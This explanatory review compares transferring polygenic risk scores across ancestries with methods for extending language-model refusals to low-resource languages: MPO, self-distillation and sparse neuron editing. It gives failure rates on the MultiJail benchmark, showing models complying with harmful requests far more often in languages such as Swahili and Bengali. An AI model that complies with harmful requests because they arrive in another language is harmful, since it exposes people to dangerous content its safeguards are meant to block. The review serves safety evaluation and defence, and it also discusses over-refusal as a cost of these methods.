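|---|---|---|
| PRS-CSx | 4.76% | 5.54% |
| PROSPER | 4.87% | 4.98% |

The researchers chose PRS-CSx, but the ranking reversed between the two groups. With about 1,000 people, an R squared near 5% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. For diastolic blood pressure, a previously published score beat PRS-CSx in the first group (4.90% against 3.75%).

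The choice of method may matter less than the choice of cohort. Krieger cites a benchmark of several methods across five biobanks where accuracy varied more between biobanks than between methods. Krieger also reports that gaps between ancestries persisted in multi-ancestry scores for coronary artery disease, the condition for which these scores are most mature.

### Mixing British and Japanese data

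In *Transfer learning for genomic prediction in underrepresented populations*, Google researchers Phloyphisut and McLean (2026) tested when the large group's data stop helping. For each of eight traits measured in both UK Biobank and BioBank Japan, they trained about 100 scores on different mixtures of British and Japanese participants, then tested them all on the same held-out Japanese people. They fitted the weights with an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets many to zero.

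Adding British participants to a training sample of 5,000 Japanese participants improved the predictions. For HDL cholesterol, the benefit ended at about 15,000 Japanese participants. Beyond that, adding more than 5,000 British participants made the score worse than training on Japanese participants alone. For traits with more similar genetics in the two countries, such as body mass index, British data remained useful until the Japanese sample reached 25,000 to 40,000 or more.

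The pooled model uses the same weight for a variant in everyone, so a large British sample can pull that weight away from the best value for Japanese people. Lehmann and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by reweighting the training data.

Even the scores fitted only to Japanese participants relied on European data, because Phloyphisut and McLean had selected the variants through an association study of all the Europeans in UK Biobank. The harm came from using British participants again, to set the weights. When the researchers also used Japanese data to select the variants, predictions improved substantially for HDL and LDL cholesterol and somewhat for blood glucose.

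With fewer than 25,000 Japanese participants, PRS-CSx did worse than the best elastic net for every trait except body mass index, even though it allows different weights in each population and so should avoid the problem. It needed a Japanese sample approaching 100,000 to match or beat the other methods for every trait except glucose. One possible reason is that a shared ψ lets noise through when the local study is small.

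Few neglected populations have a cohort of even 15,000 people, so for many traits they would probably still benefit from European data. The crossover could be quite different for most African populations, though, because they are genetically further from Europeans than Japanese people are.

### Calibrating scores by ancestry

A score that has some accuracy in every population can still have a different average in each. A clinic that uses one cut-off for everyone may then flag 5% of one group and 40% of another for reasons unrelated to disease.

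Ancestry calibration adjusts for this. Analysts use the principal components of a person's genome to predict the average score, m, and the standard deviation, s, among people of similar ancestry. The calibrated score is

z = (raw score − m) / s

Suppose one person has a raw score of 1.2 and another has a raw score of 0.5. People of similar ancestry average 0.9 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Both people therefore have a z-score of 1.5, which puts them in about the top 7% for their ancestry. A clinic using a single raw-score cut-off of 1.0 would have flagged only the first.

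The eMERGE network, a group of American medical centres that combines DNA data with health records, uses this approach in clinical reports. Lennon and colleagues describe how the network used data from genetically diverse participants in All of Us to calibrate the mean and variance of scores for ten conditions. Each report then shows whether a participant's score is high risk relative to people of similar ancestry.

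In *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that calibration can erase real differences. Their example is skin pigmentation, which is highly heritable and differs greatly between populations. When they calibrated the mean and variance of a published pigmentation score with five principal components, all the differences between continental groups disappeared.

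Their review also explains why geneticists calibrate scores. Populations can differ in average score because the markers work better in one of them, because some causal variants haven't been found, or because environmental differences biased the weights. Different allele frequencies don't prove a real genetic difference, because one population can have more trait-raising alleles at some positions and fewer at others, and these can offset each other. In simulations of traits that evolved without selection, differences in allele frequency accounted for only 4.8% of the genetic variance on average.

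Calibration removes differences in scores between groups, whether or not the differences are real. In the neutrophil example from Los Angeles, the scores differed in the wrong direction, so calibration would have removed an error. For prostate cancer, Kleman and colleagues note that a few strong variants differ greatly in frequency between populations. A man given a calibrated score could learn that his risk is average for his ancestry without learning that the average itself is high. A doctor would need to add the group's actual rate of disease back in.

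Calibration also doesn't restore lost accuracy. It shifts and rescales the scores of people with similar ancestry in the same way, so their order doesn't change. A calibrated score of 2 predicts a trait 0.89 standard deviations above average in a group where R squared is 0.20, but only 0.45 in a group where it is 0.05. Patients with that score would get the same "high risk" label in both groups, although the predicted difference from average is half as large in the second.

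The nearest equivalent in safety work is a separate refusal cut-off for each language, similar to the fix by Aziz and colleagues. But if the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, moving the cut-off can reduce harmful compliance only by increasing over-refusal.

### Copying the strength of a preference from English

A model that refuses reliably in English must give refusals a much higher probability than harmful answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured this preference and trained models to have it in other languages. For a request x, with a safe answer and a harmful one, they define the reward gap as

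gap = (log probability of safe answer) / (its length) − (log probability of harmful answer) / (its length)

Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and 0.05 in Swahili. The failure rates on the same requests were 9%, 50% and 57%.

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to minimise

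(β × gap in the new language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. If a request has a gap of 1.5 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, and β is 1, the first term is 1.96. It reaches zero when the Swahili gap is also 1.5. The second term discourages changes in English by comparing h and h₀, the trained and original models' internal representations of the English request.

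Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English examples, which they translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail before and after training. Irrelevant and garbled answers count as failures.

| Model | Average of English and five other languages | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% → 6.0% | 49.5% → 12.4% | 37.8% → 10.8% |
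| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0% → 6.8% | 20.3% → 16.5% | 14.6% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% → 30.3% | 73.0% → 53.7% | 98.1% → 92.4% |

With the same data, direct preference optimisation only reduced Llama's average to 14.7%. Qwen2.5 barely improved in Swahili, probably because it can hardly write the language.

The researchers attribute MPO's success to the detailed signal that English provides for each example, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When they replaced the English gaps with a constant 1.58 for every example, Llama's failure rate was 5.1%, slightly better than the 6.0% with MPO. Its score on a conversation test was 5.17 out of 10, compared with 5.25 with MPO. Replacing the English gaps with the much smaller Bengali ones raised the failure rate to 58.2%, but a constant of 0.1 raised it to a similar 56.9%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a large enough target,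 and English may mainly be a convenient way to choose it.

PRS-CSx is the genetic method closest to MPO. Both share one number per item across groups (ψ for each variant in PRS-CSx, the gap for each request in MPO) and let the rest vary. But PRS-CSx learns ψ from all the populations and uses each population's own data to determine the variant's effect there. MPO takes its target from English alone, so it would treat a request the same way in Swahili as in English, even if local circumstances made the request more or less dangerous.

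Scores for general knowledge, maths and conversation changed little, but those tests don't measure over-refusal. The training examples are all harmful requests, so they don't train the model to answer harmless requests that look similar.

### A model as its own teacher

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no example answers. It runs the same model in two roles. The "student" gets a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The "teacher" gets the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, while the teacher stays frozen.

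The mismatch at each token is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of

p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

Suppose there are only two options, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the teacher assigns the refusal a probability of 90% and the student assigns it 20%, the mismatch is 1.36. If the student's probability rises to 80%, the mismatch falls to 0.04.

A refinement of the basic method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher model's prediction is confident and the student's differs. These tokens tend to determine whether the model refuses. The added weighting lowered Llama-3-8B's average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%, so most of the improvement came from the basic method.

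The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The tests covered those languages and six others: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The table gives average failure rates on MultiJail across all ten languages. The last column is for the version in which the student generates the training text.

| Model | Before training | MPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
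| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 12.4% | 10.0% |

Qin and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, using MPO training data written by GPT-4o, so MPO's developers might have got better results from the method. Still, the improvement in languages missing from training is striking. For example, Llama-3's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

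Both parts of the teacher's extra information mattered. When the teacher had only the English request, Llama-3's average failure rate was 7.0% and its general knowledge score fell from 48 to 30. When the teacher had a ready-made refusal instead, the failure rate was 11.6% and the knowledge score fell to 19. With the full method, the knowledge score stayed at 48.

Self-distillation resembles transfer learning in genetics, where analysts start with weights from a large population and adjust them to fit a smaller one, but the correction comes from a different source. A geneticist adjusts the weights for a Japanese score using the measured traits of Japanese people. Training that score to reproduce a European score's predictions would just copy the European errors. Self-distillation works because a developer can translate a Bengali request into English and get a better answer from the same model,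 a step that has no equivalent in genetics.

The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, including unnecessary refusals. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's low failure rate on harmful requests doesn't guarantee that it never refuses harmless ones. Their main tests of usefulness cover general knowledge and maths, so they would be poor at detecting unnecessary refusals.

### Editing a small set of neurons

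A third method changes the model with a single calculation instead of training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first look for neurons whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless requests. In low-resource languages, these "safety neurons" overlap less with the English ones, so simply amplifying the English neurons doesn't work equally well everywhere. The researchers instead change the weights feeding into the safety neurons so that harmful requests in other languages produce activity closer to the English pattern. They choose the change, ΔW, that minimises

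‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm and X_safe are that layer's inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and D is the difference between the English activity and the current activity. The first term closes that difference, the second limits changes for harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. The researchers also restrict ΔW to a few independent directions, which gives an exact solution without repeated training steps.

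Suppose a layer has one input and one neuron, the input is 2 for a harmful Bengali request and 1 for a harmless one, and D is 3. Increasing the weight by 1.5 would close the whole difference but also raise the harmless activity by 1.5. With γ at 1 and λ at 0, the best change is (2 × 3)/(2² + 1²) = 1.2. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so the method can look for directions that are nearly absent from harmless requests.

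The tests covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew, with 313 harmful requests in each. These are the numbers of unsafe answers before and after editing in three of the languages:

| Model | English | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

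The increases in Hebrew are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the edit helped Llama there. MPO usually did better than editing, and combining them did better still. In Qwen2.5-7B, MPO reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 25, and adding the edit reduced them to 11.

PolyPred is the genetic method most similar to Liang and colleagues' method, because it is also designed to find the few parts that matter and rely on them. But locating a causal variant only improves an estimate, while Liang and colleagues change the system itself, as if a geneticist could edit Japanese genomes until a European score worked on them.

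Of the three methods, only this one has a term for harmless requests in its objective. That should help limit over-refusal, but only for the kinds of harmless request that the researchers included. Maths and general knowledge scores stayed close to their original levels in most models, but those tests again contain few requests that look dangerous.

The failure rates also aren't comparable with those for MPO and self-distillation. Liang and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if a guard model flags it as unsafe, so a garbled reply normally passes. Qin and colleagues also count invalid answers as failures. By their count, Qwen3-8B failed on 67.6% of Swahili requests after self-distillation, with 6.7% of its answers unsafe and the other 61% invalid.

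### Whether transfer removes the need for local data

Geneticists can't build a good score for a group without any data from that group. PRS-CSx normally uses that data twice, once for the association study and again to find the best mix of scores. Zhang and colleagues set aside 2,030 Chinese participants for tuning and tested on two other groups. Because they looked at the results from both test groups before choosing PRS-CSx, even its accuracy in the second group may be slightly overstated.

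Language models seem to need less local training data than polygenic scores do, which fits the evidence that models often represent harm similarly across languages. MPO used 100 translated examples per language, and sparse weight editing used translated harmful and harmless requests. Self-distillation improved refusals in six languages with no training examples in any of them. But training without local examples isn't dependable, since the repair by Aziz and colleagues made Llama worse when it used none.

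Developers still need data from the poorly covered group to check whether a method has transferred. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a preference-tuning method called ORPO reduced Llama-3's average failure rate from 21.2% to 11.1% but raised its failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 77.5%. A developer who looked only at the average, or tested every language except Swahili, would have concluded that the method worked.

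A useful check needs more than a few prompts. After self-distillation, Llama-3 failed on 4.1% of 315 Swahili requests, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. That range is narrow enough to confirm a large improvement but too wide to choose between two good methods. Developers would also need to measure over-refusal in Swahili.
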